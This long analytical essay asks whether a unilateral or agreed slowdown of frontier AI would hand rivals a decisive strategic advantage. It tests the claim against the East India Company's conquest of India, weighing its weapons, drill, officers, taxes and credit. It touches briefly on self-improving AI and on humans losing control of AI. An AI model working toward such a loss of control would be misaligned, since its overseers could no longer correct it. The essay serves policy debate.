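# Would slowing superintelligence development hand rivals a decisive lead? The argument from small technological gaps and conquest

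## The argument, step by step

People who oppose slowing the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that whoever slows down will lose to whoever does not. The question is whether a country that held back its most advanced AI would give its rivals a lead it could never close. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Hours later President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026).

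American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used these fears to argue against regulation. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The investor Marc Andreessen later called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Both men had money at stake, which is a reason to check their argument but doesn't show that it is false.

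For years "the AI race" could mean ordinary commercial competition. In a stronger version of the idea, the first country to build powerful enough AI gets to decide the future of civilisation. Mateusz, who wrote about AI arms races on the forum LessWrong for Convergence Analysis, dates the rise of this version to 2024 and traces its spread mainly to two essays. One is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and the other is by Amodei, who now wants to slow down but still wants democracies to stay ahead.

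### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, similarly described it as AI that would surpass humans across "virtually all domains", though he thought the idea was a poor guide for policy. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time.

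A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another in AI, usually measured in months. For example, if Chinese companies would need eight months to match today's best American model, the American lead is eight months. That number leaves a lot out. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asked which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long.

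A technological gap is the difference between two sides in weapons, or in the technology behind them, at a given moment. How large a gap a lead of a few months creates depends on how fast the technology is advancing. An air force that is six months behind in a slow-moving field flies almost the same aircraft as its rival. If the field went through decades of progress in those six months, the air force would be hopelessly outclassed. Much of the disagreement about AI is about which of these cases it resembles.

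The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the definition Mateusz quotes. A country that could win a war against any rival, but only with heavy losses, would not meet this very high bar. Neither would a country whose AI let it get favorable terms in every negotiation.

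A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier AI development. A pause is a slowdown to zero, while pacing lets development continue, but only as fast as safety work can keep up. A slowdown is unilateral if one country or its companies slow while rivals remain free to continue, and multilateral if rival countries agree to slow together. An agreement among American and European companies that left Chinese companies free to continue would therefore affect the lead over China just as a unilateral slowdown would.

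### The five premises

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Small technological gaps have been enough for lasting conquest.
2. A lead of months in AI would amount to a gap at least as large.
3. The holder of such a lead could turn it into lasting dominance before rivals caught up or struck back.
4. A country that slows down alone loses its lead to a rival that does not.
5. No agreement can reliably make rivals slow down too.

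The conclusion is that any slowdown, alone or by agreement, exposes a country to permanent domination by a rival.

The British conquest of India illustrates the first premise. In the mid-eighteenth century the East India Company was a trading firm with a few coastal settlements, and the Indian states around it had muskets and cannon too. The Company used them somewhat better, because its infantry drilled harder and fired faster and its gunners were more skilled. At Plassey in 1757 it beat the far larger army of the ruler of Bengal, and British rule in India lasted until 1947. A defender of the argument would add that someone comparing the two armies in 1750 would have seen the same kinds of weapons and would hardly have predicted nearly two centuries of foreign rule. On this view, a lead of a few months in AI should not reassure anyone just because it sounds small. Critics answer that money,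 credit and political division among the Indian states decided the conquest.

The first premise depends heavily on the word "enough". If better musketry brought lasting rule only to invaders who could also borrow heavily and find local allies, the premise is true only in some situations. The argument about AI would then have to show that the owner of a superintelligence would find such conditions or could create them.

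The best-known comparison for the second premise is the Gulf War of 1991, which Aschenbrenner discusses in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). An American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, a difference that Aschenbrenner says "wasn't godlike or unfathomable". He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

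The comparison shows that a moderate gap can settle a battle very quickly. It is weaker support for the premise, because Aschenbrenner describes a lead of years and the premise is about a lead of months. A lead of months would be comparable only if AI sped up other research so much that a few months produced years' worth of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead could be decisive even if AI improved gradually. The Gulf War also provides little evidence about lasting dominance, since Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power for another twelve years.

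The third premise, that a lead can become lasting dominance, depends on what a follower has while it is behind. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander contrasted nuclear weapons, without which a country has only ordinary bombs, with stealth aircraft, where a rival without the best ones still has slightly worse ones. Alexander thought that AI would normally be like stealth aircraft, and that a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI. He allowed one exception, a feedback loop in which AI improves itself so fast that the leading country gains thousands of years of technology almost overnight.

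In 2023 Alexander was sceptical of that exception because computing power limited how fast AI could improve. The exception is harder to dismiss now. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. This is far short of an overnight leap, and Amodei's account does not establish how far the process can go, but defenders of the third premise no longer have to rely on a purely hypothetical mechanism.

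The fourth premise is too strong, because a country with a lead can slow down somewhat and still be ahead. If its lead is eight months and it takes six months longer to build its next model, the lead shrinks to two months, provided the follower keeps its old speed. Amodei accepts the premise in this weaker form. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his argument that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow, and that slowing beyond it would let Chinese projects move ahead. The eight-month example also assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. If part of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, the follower will slow down too.

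The fifth premise is about trust. A country that breaks an agreement while the others keep it gains the lead that the agreement was meant to prevent, and the more valuable that lead is, the greater the temptation to break the agreement. Kumari reports that Amodei considers a broad limit on the speed of AI development much harder to achieve than narrower agreements, such as a ban on certain dangerous uses, because the incentive to defect could be enormous. Amodei thinks an agreement could still hold if the parties could verify it well, or if it covered so little that a breach would bring no overwhelming military advantage.

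### Slowing alone and slowing together

The case against a unilateral slowdown needs only premises 3 and 4. If slowing alone gives up the lead, and the new leader can turn it into lasting dominance, then slowing alone risks lasting domination. Premises 1 and 2 only support premise 3, so the history of India matters less to the conclusion. If the critics are right about India, the argument loses a piece of evidence, but someone could still believe in lasting dominance for other reasons, such as expecting AI to improve itself very fast. If the defenders are right, that would not show that a lead in AI would work the same way. Premise 3 requires the leader to win before a rival can strike back, and China has nuclear weapons, while the states the Company fought could not destroy London.

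The case against a multilateral slowdown also needs premise 5. If all rivals slow equally, nobody loses a lead and premise 4 doesn't apply. It applies again once somebody cheats, because a country that keeps an agreement while its rival secretly breaks it has in effect slowed alone. How quickly the parties must detect cheating depends on how large a lead has to be to be decisive. If a two-month lead were decisive, an agreement would fail unless they could detect a breach within weeks, but if only a lead of many years were decisive, fairly loose inspection would be enough. Someone who doubts that small gaps decide much should therefore also be more hopeful about agreements.

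Whether an objection works depends on which of these proposals it answers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most people who discuss a complete pause want a mutual one. The campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Without premise 5, the objection that China would carry on if America stopped doesn't answer a proposal for a mutual pause.

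Defenders of the argument do not have to be certain of its premises, because permanent domination by a rival would be so bad that even a modest chance of it could outweigh the benefits of a few months' delay. But supporters of a slowdown can reason in the same way. They fear that people will lose control of AI, which could be just as permanent, and they think a slowdown makes that less likely. The size of the stakes therefore does not favour either side until someone estimates the probabilities.

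### Useful, decisive, worth racing for

People who talk about winning the AI race often fail to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a lead is useful, that it is decisive, and that racing is the best way to keep it.

Few people dispute that a lead is useful. Alexander, who thinks most technologies are not races, grants that better AI might tip the balance in a badly timed war. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, calls himself "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage" and still wants the United States to come out ahead. He thinks that means building more power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI.

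Calling a lead decisive is a much stronger claim. Mateusz splits it into two parts. The first is that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, and the second is that the United States could get such AI in present conditions, soon enough to justify the cost. A person can accept the first and reject the second. Mateusz doubts the second, partly because being much more powerful than an opponent has often not been enough. The United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker enemies. Iraq is therefore used as evidence on both sides of the debate, with the 1991 war showing what a technological gap can achieve and the years after 2003 showing its limits. But the later war did remove the Iraqi government, so it better illustrates the difficulty of ruling a country than of defeating one, and lasting dominance would require doing both.

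Even if a lead would be decisive, it would not follow that racing is the best policy, because rivals react. Mateusz treats the claim that racing is best as a separate thesis, along with the assumption that American dominance would be good, and notes that race advocates usually leave the other steps implicit. In late 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. Mateusz found no good evidence as of early 2025 that China was seeking world domination through AI, and warned that such a programme might itself start a race.

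Mateusz credits Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman with pointing out a further difficulty, that racing for a lead is more dangerous the more decisive the lead would be. A government that expects to lose everything if its rival finishes first has a strong reason to attack before that happens, and both sides have a reason to neglect safety. If the lead turns out not to be decisive, the race may end in a stand-off between two heavily armed powers, much like the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

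A country can also seek an advantage without committing to a race. The research organisation RAND has proposed that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, since nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), the plan includes better knowledge of AI systems at home and abroad, and technology for verifying agreements the United States might later want to make.

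## How large the gap between British and Indian armies was

Indian rulers had fought with gunpowder for more than two centuries before the East India Company began to conquer territory. Babur, who founded the Mughal Empire in northern India, used cannon to hold off enemy cavalry in 1527. The gap in the eighteenth century was therefore in how each side used gunpowder. It had several parts, which closed at different speeds, so whether it was small depends on the part and the date. Indian rulers first saw large units of European-style infantry fight in the 1740s. By 1849, when the Company annexed the Punjab, it had fought several Indian armies that looked a lot like its own.

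### Muskets, field guns and drill

Stewart Gordon's *The limited adoption of European-style military forces by eighteenth century rulers* (1998) describes Mughal armies as mainly heavy cavalry. A trooper wore mail and plate and shot a short, powerful bow from the saddle. Battles opened with cannon fire, and then the horsemen charged, first with arrows and then with swords. The fight usually went on until one commander died, was captured or left the field, and then his whole army ran. Foot soldiers with firearms had such low status that the pay records listed them alongside litter bearers and carpenters.

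Those foot soldiers carried matchlocks, which fire when the trigger lowers a smouldering cord into the gunpowder. The soldier had to keep the cord lit, dry and away from everyone's powder. Matchlocks were also slow to load. Well into the seventeenth century, a horseman could shoot six arrows in the time a matchlock man needed for one shot. A flintlock makes its own spark by striking flint against steel. Men with flintlocks could load faster and stand shoulder to shoulder safely, and by the mid-eighteenth century the best European infantry could sustain three shots a minute. Their muskets also took a socket bayonet, a blade that fits around the muzzle without blocking it, so a soldier could fire and then use the same weapon as a pike.

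Artillery differed just as much. Sixteenth-century Mughal guns fired about twice an hour and were too heavy to move with the battle. Gordon reports solid progress with field guns after that, but they stayed heavy and slow. In the first half of the eighteenth century, European governments standardised their guns and shot, and their gunners got guns light enough to keep up with marching infantry. Crews placed these at the ends of the infantry line and fired at an angle down the opposing line, so that one ball could hit many men.

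Drill let infantry stop a cavalry charge with slow, short-ranged muskets. Muskets of the period had an effective range of eighty yards at best, which a galloping horse covers in under ten seconds. A soldier who fired three times a minute needed twenty seconds between shots, so he could shoot only once at a horseman within range. If the whole line fired together and the charge kept coming, the men had only their bayonets left. Officers therefore made the line fire in sections, one after another, so that some muskets were always loaded. The men had to stand still and hold their fire while the horses came at them, which a crowd with the same flintlocks could not have done. A small detachment could not have stopped a charge this way either, and Gordon puts the minimum at about 200 men, or more if they had no artillery.

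The last difference was command. A European-style unit had a hierarchy of officers, so it could keep fighting, or retreat in order, after losing its commander.

Some historians treat weapons and training as a single package. Lorge (2012), in *The military revolution in South Asia, 1750–1850*, writes that flintlocks with socket bayonets, combined with European training, shifted the balance away from cavalry. But it matters which part of the package won the battles, because a ruler could buy muskets within a season but needed years to train men to use them in line, and longer still to produce officers.

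### Adyar and Buxar

Two battles near Madras in 1746, two days apart, show the effects of guns and drill almost separately. The French, at war with Britain, had taken the town from the East India Company. The Nawab of Arcot, who ruled the surrounding country, sent his son Mahfuz Khan with about 10,000 men to take it from them. On 2 November, 400 men came out of the town with two field guns. According to Rickard's *Battle of Madras, 2 November 1746* (2011), the guns struck down seventy Indian horsemen, and the panic spread until the entire army abandoned its camp. Seventy men were less than one per cent of the army. History of War's *Battle of St. Thome, 4 November 1746* attributes the panic to the rapid fire, which soldiers used to slow, heavy guns would hardly have expected.

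Mahfuz Khan rallied his men and took up a strong position on the Adyar river to block a French relief force under a Swiss officer named Paradis. Paradis had 700 sepoys (Indian soldiers trained, paid and commanded by a European company) and 250 Europeans according to History of War, or 230 Europeans according to FIBIS's *Battle of St Thomé*. He had no artillery. His men waded the river, fired a volley and charged with the bayonet. An army ten times their size broke and fled, and Paradis's force lost almost nobody.

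Paradis had no cannon, so he won with muskets, bayonets, drill and nerve. About three-quarters of his men were Indians recruited locally, who had learned whatever made them so much better than their opponents within a few years. The gap was therefore wide enough to overcome odds of ten to one, but an Indian ruler with good instructors could hope to close it. Surprise also helped Paradis, because the Nawab's army was meeting this kind of warfare for the first time.

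The surprise had worn off by October 1764, when the Company fought the allied forces of the Mughal emperor, the ruler of Awadh and Mir Qasim, whom it had driven out of Bengal, at Buxar on the Ganges. Hector Munro commanded about 7,000 men for the Company, more than four-fifths of them Indian, against perhaps 40,000. He won and captured more than 130 guns, and about 2,000 of the allies' men died. But more than 800 of Munro's men were killed or wounded, over a tenth of his force, whereas Paradis had lost almost no one.

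This was partly because his opponents had begun to copy European armies. Mir Qasim had raised 25,000 infantry under a European soldier of fortune, Walter Reinhard, and a regiment of gunners under European officers. Reinhard fought on the allied side at Buxar. The Company also borrowed from Indian armies, using Indian cavalry in the battle. It found the cavalry useful but disbanded the units the next year. According to Gordon, it feared that Indian horsemen would learn the massed charges that overran infantry in Europe.

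### Wadgaon and Pollilur

The Company suffered two of its worst defeats in the generation after Adyar, which suggests the gap was less decisive than that battle made it look.

In the winter of 1778–79 the East India Company's Bombay government sent about 3,900 men up the Western Ghats, the mountains behind the coast, to install its own candidate at Pune. Pune was the seat of the Peshwa, the chief minister who headed the Marathas, a confederacy of rulers who dominated western and central India. The Marathas avoided a pitched battle, destroyed food and fodder ahead of the column and harried it with cavalry. About twenty miles from Pune the British commanders gave up, threw their heavy guns into a pond and retreated by night. The Marathas surrounded them at Wadgaon in January 1779 and made them sign away the Bombay government's recent conquests, though the Company's senior officials later disowned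 the agreement. Gordon, who seems to mean this expedition although he dates it to the early 1770s, attributes the defeat to the loss of supplies and notes that the Marathas had used such tactics against the Mughals for a century. New-style infantry couldn't live by foraging as cavalry did, and its rate of fire was no use without grain and ammunition.

The Battle of Pollilur, in September 1780, was bloodier. Haidar Ali, ruler of Mysore in southern India, and his son Tipu caught a Company detachment of about 3,800 men under William Baillie as it tried to join the main British army nearby. Baillie's infantry formed a square and beat off repeated charges, much as the theory predicted. Then its ammunition carts blew up, its fire slackened, and the Mysore cavalry broke in. Haidar's army killed or captured nearly the whole force.

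Haidar had far more men than Baillie, but Mahfuz Khan had also far outnumbered his opponents at Adyar and still lost. Haidar's numbers made a difference because by 1780 the Mysore army also had good artillery and infantry steady enough to hold an enemy in place.

### How Indian states caught up

To protect its advantage, the Company's directors in London ordered that no foreigner, Indian or Roman Catholic of any nation enter its ammunition workshops, even out of curiosity. The order came too late to keep much secret. In 1756, ten years after Adyar, the Peshwa was already asking the British for troops and artillery. Other rulers hired individual Europeans who knew the system, and many were available.

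Mysore went furthest. Tipu, who succeeded Haidar in 1782, had an officer corps, uniforms, training manuals and an order of battle that Gordon ranks with those of any European army of the day. He also gave his infantry regimental colours and medals. Mysore's best-known weapon was an Indian-made rocket that flew farther because its iron case held a higher pressure than paper or bamboo. It was inaccurate, but it could scatter cavalry and the bullocks that pulled an enemy's guns. The British copied it after they killed Tipu and took his capital in 1799. Kaushik Roy (2011), in *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, notes that the Company's army used its own rocket batteries at Sobraon in 1846.

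Mahadji Sindia (or Shinde), the most powerful Maratha prince, employed Benoît de Boigne, a soldier from Savoy. De Boigne raised infantry battalions with field guns, about 8,000 men by Gordon's count, who fought beside 20,000 traditional cavalry. His successor, Pierre Perron, commanded four such brigades by 1803. Pemble (1976), in *Resources and Techniques in the Second Maratha War*, found that Perron was trying in 1802 to bring each brigade up to ten battalions of 716 muskets, though a British envoy thought the battalions "very incomplete". Some Maratha weapons seem to have been the Company's discards, since it later began shipping worn-out arms back to Europe to stop the supply.

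Many rulers had good reasons not to adopt the new system of drilled infantry. Local families of horsemen served an Indian ruler in return for a *watan*, a hereditary right to a share of the taxes from their home district. Drilled infantry needed regular cash wages, and a ruler could raise the cash only by taking that revenue back. The horsemen would also lose their chance to win distinctions such as robes of honour, which were not awarded for standing in line and firing on command. Gordon finds that the keenest adopters owed little to an old nobility. Tipu belonged to a family that had usurped its throne, and Ranjit Singh, who founded the Sikh kingdom in the Punjab, led a movement with a peasant base.

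Catching up did not guarantee survival either. Tipu lost his kingdom and his life, while hundreds of small cavalry states lasted into the nineteenth century as princely states under British supremacy. Gordon concludes that adopting the European system did not decide whether a state survived. He thinks the small states survived because they threatened the Company less, and his evidence does not show that the old cavalry could have beaten it.

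### The Maratha guns of 1803

By 1803 Sindia's regular battalions were often indistinguishable from the Company's in uniform, drill and ethnic origin, according to Randolf Cooper's *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India* (2003). John Collins, the British envoy at Sindia's court, warned Arthur Wellesley, the British commander in the south, that the Maratha infantry and guns would astonish him.

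At Assaye, in central India, on 23 September 1803, Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, met the combined army of Sindia and the Raja of Berar, which had tens of thousands of cavalry, more than 10,000 drilled infantry and about a hundred guns. He crossed a river beyond the enemy's left, hoping to attack the infantry from the side. The Marathas saw him coming and turned their line to face him, which only well-drilled troops can do quickly.

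Wellesley reported in his dispatch to the Governor-General that his troops then advanced under cannon fire "the Execution of which was terrible" and drove the enemy from the guns "only by the Bayonet". Some Maratha gunners lay among the bodies until the British line had passed, then got up and fired into it from behind. Part of the Maratha infantry marched off in good order. Wellesley took ninety guns and lost nearly 1,600 killed, wounded and missing, at least a fifth of his regular troops on the field.

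A general who has lost that many men has a motive to praise the enemy's artillery, but other evidence also suggests that the Maratha guns were good. Kaushik Roy records that Sindia's artillery followed the Gribeauval system, the French scheme of lighter, standardised field guns that Napoleon's armies also used. Cooper calls the superiority of British artillery "alleged". Reviewing Cooper's book for RUSI, a British defence institute, Emrys Chew notes that British officers had to acknowledge how lethal Maratha guns were at the siege of Agra, and that the guns that burst were often European-made. Chew adds that bayonet and cavalry charges did more for the British at Assaye than any advantage in firepower.

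The captured guns also show that the Marathas were not short of artillery. Wellesley took 38 more at Argaum two months after Assaye, according to the report in The Gazette. Gerard Lake, who commanded in the north, took 72 at Laswari, where about 800 of his own men were killed or wounded, as EBSCO's *Battle of Laswari* records. Including those taken at Assaye, the British captured 200 guns in three battles. The Marathas lacked a way to get their guns off the field. Pemble found that they had almost no horse artillery, meaning light guns whose whole crew rides and can keep pace with cavalry. A gap in equipment therefore remained in 1803, but it was narrow and affected how well guns moved more than how well they fired.

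Sindia's battalions were also short of officers. An officer who deserted to the British from the first brigade said it had 15 of its 26. Another brigade had only four. Most of the majors, captains and lieutenants had been Englishmen or the sons of English fathers and Indian mothers, and the Governor-General had offered to provide for those who left Sindia's service. After the battle of Laswari, Lake wrote that the result would have been extremely doubtful if the Maratha infantry had still had its French officers.

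Pemble disagrees with older histories that blamed the defeat on the Marathas' decision to fight in the European style instead of keeping to raiding cavalry. He thinks the Marathas were competent in the new style, the British victory was "hard won", and the Marathas would probably have lost by a wider margin with their old methods.

### The Sikh wars

The last Indian army of the European type was the Khalsa, the army of the Sikh kingdom. Ranjit Singh had hired veterans of Napoleon's armies to train its regulars, and they wore red coats like the British. The National Army Museum's *First Sikh War* calls the Khalsa probably the most formidable opponent the British faced in the subcontinent and rates its artillery very highly. Its cavalry was less disciplined. In December 1845, six years after Ranjit Singh's death, the Khalsa crossed the Sutlej river into British territory.

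At Mudki, the first battle, the British had 12,000 men and 42 guns against a Sikh force of 14,000 men and 22 guns. A cavalry charge turned the Sikh flank, but the Sikh guns caused heavy losses and killed senior officers. Three days later, 18,000 British and Indian troops attacked about 40,000 Sikhs behind earthworks at Ferozeshah. They needed two days to drive the Sikhs out, and roughly 2,400 of them were killed or wounded. A fresh Sikh army then arrived while the British were exhausted and short of supplies, but it withdrew for reasons that remain disputed. The Governor-General, Henry Hardinge, said "One more such victory and we are undone," according to History Today's *Ferozeshah and the Sikh War, December 1845*.

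The battle of Aliwal, in January 1846, went far better for the British, who lost 475 men while the Sikhs lost about 3,000. The war ended in February at Sobraon, where the Sikhs fought with their backs to the river and lost perhaps 10,000 men to the British side's 2,000 or more. Two Sikh commanders, Lal Singh and Tej Singh, were later accused of helping the British throughout the war. If the accusations are true, the campaign is a poor test of the two armies' quality, because the Sikh army fought under generals who wanted it to lose.

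The second war, in 1848–49, was just as uneven. At Chillianwala the British lost over 2,000 men in an indecisive fight. At Gujrat, a month later, they bombarded the Sikh position for hours with about a hundred guns against some sixty, then won with fewer than a hundred British dead. They annexed the Punjab that spring. Artillery decided Gujrat, but mainly because the British had more and heavier guns, and any army with enough money could have brought as many.

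### Conquest after the gap had narrowed

The order of events is some evidence against the first premise. In the 1740s, when 950 drilled men could rout 10,000, the Company held only a few coastal settlements. It finally defeated Mysore only in 1799, long after Mysore had destroyed a British force in open battle. It defeated Sindia and the Sikhs when their infantry and guns matched its own. If the weapons gap had driven the conquest, victories should have become rarer as the gap closed. They did become harder to win, but the Company's territory kept growing.

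Tirthankar Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, describes the puzzle that British and Indian military knowledge converged even as the two sides' results on the battlefield diverged. For the convergence he draws on Pemble and on Kaushik Roy's article "Military Synthesis in South Asia". Pradeep Barua also found that both sides learned. Indian rulers learned to pay regular salaries, build armouries and train units that could retreat without a rout. British commanders learned to plan around the monsoon and, with better siege guns, stopped treating forts as decisive.

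A defender of the premise could fairly reply that the Company won Bengal, one of the two richest regions of India, while its military advantage was still considerable, between Plassey in 1757 and the settlement that followed Buxar in 1764. That early gap may have brought in the revenue that paid for the later, closer wars. This would rescue part of the premise, but only if money was the link between the better army of 1757 and the empire of 1849.

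The defender could also say that the remaining gap, though narrow, was still enough. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the British defeated the Marathas in 1803 with a narrow advantage after surrendering to them at Wadgaon in 1779 with a wider one. Something other than the size of the gap must have changed.

### Whether drill and supply count as technology

The best reply to the puzzle is that this comparison has counted too little as technology. Drill, officer training and ways of feeding an army two hundred miles from its base are techniques that people invent, improve and copy, as they do with muskets. If these count, the gap in 1803 was wider than a comparison of cannon suggests. Wellesley's campaigns offer some support. King's Collections' *Indian campaign* describes supply lines hundreds of miles long, along which he organised local traders to feed his soldiers so that they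 did not have to plunder the countryside. A column supplied this way was much less likely to end as the one at Wadgaon did. He also worked on his infantry's discipline under fire.

The reply has a good deal of truth in it, but the Company's methods were less European than it suggests. Wellesley's suppliers were Indian merchants. According to Pemble's notes, Bombay and Madras set up regular supply departments only in 1810, seven years after Assaye. Kaushik Roy argues that the Company blended European military institutions with Indian ones into a hybrid that depended on Indian soldiers, animals and money. Tipu, Sindia and Ranjit Singh also managed to copy European drill.

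An officer corps was much harder to copy. Gordon found that no Indian ruler turned his cavalry nobles into trained and well-rewarded infantry leaders. All of them relied on hired Europeans, who had no ties of land or kinship to the ruler. This reliance could hurt an army, as it did Sindia's brigades. If officers count as technology, this part of the gap stayed open through 1803, and it plausibly mattered more than any difference in weapons.

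But if "technology" includes all this, the gap was not small. European armies had taken more than two centuries to get from the first infantry that could sometimes stop heavy cavalry to the regiments of the 1740s, with their drill, officers and the tax systems that paid for them. The argument that small gaps suffice is inconsistent if technology is defined more narrowly when measuring the gap than when explaining the victory. A defender of the argument can still say that the gap *looked* small, because an officer corps is harder to see than a musket. That is a valid point, but it supports a different conclusion, that a list of each side's weapons can badly understate the difference between them.

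The gap was also decades long. Mysore could not destroy a Company force in the open field until more than thirty years after Adyar, and the Marathas took more than fifty years to field artillery as good as Wellesley's. Weapons changed slowly in the eighteenth century, so the two sides had similar muskets despite this lead.

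## Money, credit and divided rivals in the conquest of India

The Marathas forced a Company army to surrender in 1779 but lost to another in 1803, even though their guns and drill had largely caught up with the Company's by then. Historians who doubt that weapons explain the conquest argue that the Company won because the Mughal Empire had collapsed, because the Company had gained control of the richest taxes in India, and because it could hire Indian soldiers, borrow from Indian bankers and deal with Indian rulers one at a time.

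### The collapse of Mughal power

The Mughal Empire began to break up within a few years of the emperor Aurangzeb's death in 1707. Roy divides its successor states into two kinds. The emperor's governors became independent in all but name in Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad, which had rich land but weak armies. Military commanders took power among the Marathas, in Mysore and later in the Punjab, where armies were usually strong and the land poorer.

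The commanders got part of their income by threatening the governors. Roy describes a market for protection, in which a rich, weak ruler paid one army to keep a worse one away. In the 1750s the Marathas and the Afghans dominated this market in northern India. In January 1761 an Afghan-led alliance destroyed a Maratha army at Panipat, north of Delhi, but the Afghans soon had to go home because their troops were mutinous. The Company took no part in the battle, but its two strongest competitors were weakened for some years just as it was becoming a power in Bengal.

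The collapse explains why there was so much to win, but not why a trading company won it, since several Indian states had the same opportunity.

### Plassey

In June 1756 Siraj-ud-daulah, the Nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. The Company sent Robert Clive from Madras by sea with troops and warships, and he retook the town early in 1757. He then joined a plot to replace the Nawab with Mir Jafar, a senior general who wanted the throne. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who handled much of the Nawab's tax money, backed the plot because they wanted a ruler who would threaten them less.

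The armies met at Plassey on 23 June. Clive had about 3,000 men, 900 of them Europeans, against perhaps 50,000. According to UCLA's *Battle of Plassey*, the outcome was settled long before the battle, because most of the Nawab's soldiers had taken bribes to surrender early or change sides. The historian K. M. Panikkar, whom Roy quotes, called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Mir Jafar's troops stood and watched. The fighting lasted a few hours and killed fewer than thirty of the Company's men.

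Plassey is therefore poor evidence that slightly better musketry could beat a huge army, but the Company's army still mattered. The plotters already had money and much of the Nawab's own army, yet they wanted Clive's 3,000 men too. Some of the Nawab's troops stayed loyal and attacked, and the Company's guns drove them back while Mir Jafar, who had kept in touch with both sides, waited to see who would win. If Clive's men had run, Mir Jafar might well have stayed with the Nawab.

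Roy also rejects the idea that Europeans were simply better at intrigue, a practice the ancient Indian manuals of statecraft all recommended. Bribery explains the Company's victory at Plassey better than its long-run success.

### The taxes of Bengal

The Company made Mir Jafar Nawab, and he paid heavily for it, with £234,000 going to Clive alone. The Company gained more after the battle of Buxar, when the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa, in August 1765. *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020) describes the grant as burdening a trading company with the economic, judicial and military duties of a territorial empire.

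Roy puts Bengal's revenue at about £2 million in the last days of the Nawabs and more than £5 million 25 years after the Company took over, though the rise was gradual and a famine in 1770 wiped out some of the early gains. The increase came from taking a larger share from the landlords who collected the tax, not from higher yields. Under the Nawabs, a landlord who held money back risked a visit from an official with armed men but rarely lost his estate. The Company gave landlords a firmer title, which they could defend in its courts, and auctioned off the estates of those who did not pay. The Permanent Settlement of 1793 made this the general rule. Bankers and officials bought many of the estates, and within a few years the old military families had disappeared from the landlord class.

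Indian rulers at war tended to raise troops by giving commanders the right to a district's taxes. This got them soldiers immediately but reduced their income for years afterwards. Tipu of Mysore tried to avoid this by dealing directly with the cultivators, but he still had to work through village officers whom he openly distrusted, and Roy doubts that his regulations changed much.

Roy's estimates of yearly revenue show how far the two sides had moved apart.

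| Territory | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|
| Company territories | £3 million (1764), £8 million (1800), £13 million (1818) |
| The Peshwa | £4 million (1764), £4 million (1800), £1.6 million (1818) |
| Mysore | £0.8 million (1770), £2.8 million (1792), £0.4 million (1799, after its defeat and partition) |

The Company's figures are the most reliable, because it had to show accounts to Parliament. Few accounts from Indian states survive in a usable form. Two estimates put the combined revenue of all the Maratha rulers at £12 million in 1792 and £16 million in 1800, which would be well above the Company's. Roy thinks these estimates hugely exaggerate what the Marathas could raise. Even if they were right, the Maratha chiefs kept separate budgets, so no single treasury could have spent the money.

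Geography helped the Company too. Land in the Ganges floodplain may have been four times as productive as land in the dry interior. Bengal produced about £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, compared with £33 in the Peshwa's lands in 1800 and £14 in what was left of Mysore. A small, rich territory is also cheaper to govern and police. But Bengal had the same soil under the Nawabs, who never came close to dominating India, so Roy concludes that the Company's way of collecting taxes mattered as well as its land.

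### The market in soldiers

The Company and its rivals spent similar shares of their revenue on war. The Company's three governments in India spent 81 per cent of theirs on their armies in 1796–97, and the Peshwa spent about 80 per cent of his around 1780. But the Company's total was growing, and its army grew with it, from 3,000 men at Plassey to a standing force of 153,000 in 1808. The Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, a review of William Dalrymple's history of the Company, puts the army at nearly 200,000 in 1803, twice the size of the British army at home.

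Most of these men were sepoys commanded by a small number of European officers. The Bengal army recruited mainly Brahmin and Rajput peasants from Awadh and Benares, and kept up caste distinctions in the barracks so that the men felt they had higher standing there than at home. Recruiters in Bombay deliberately drew from further down the caste order, and those in Madras let no single community dominate.

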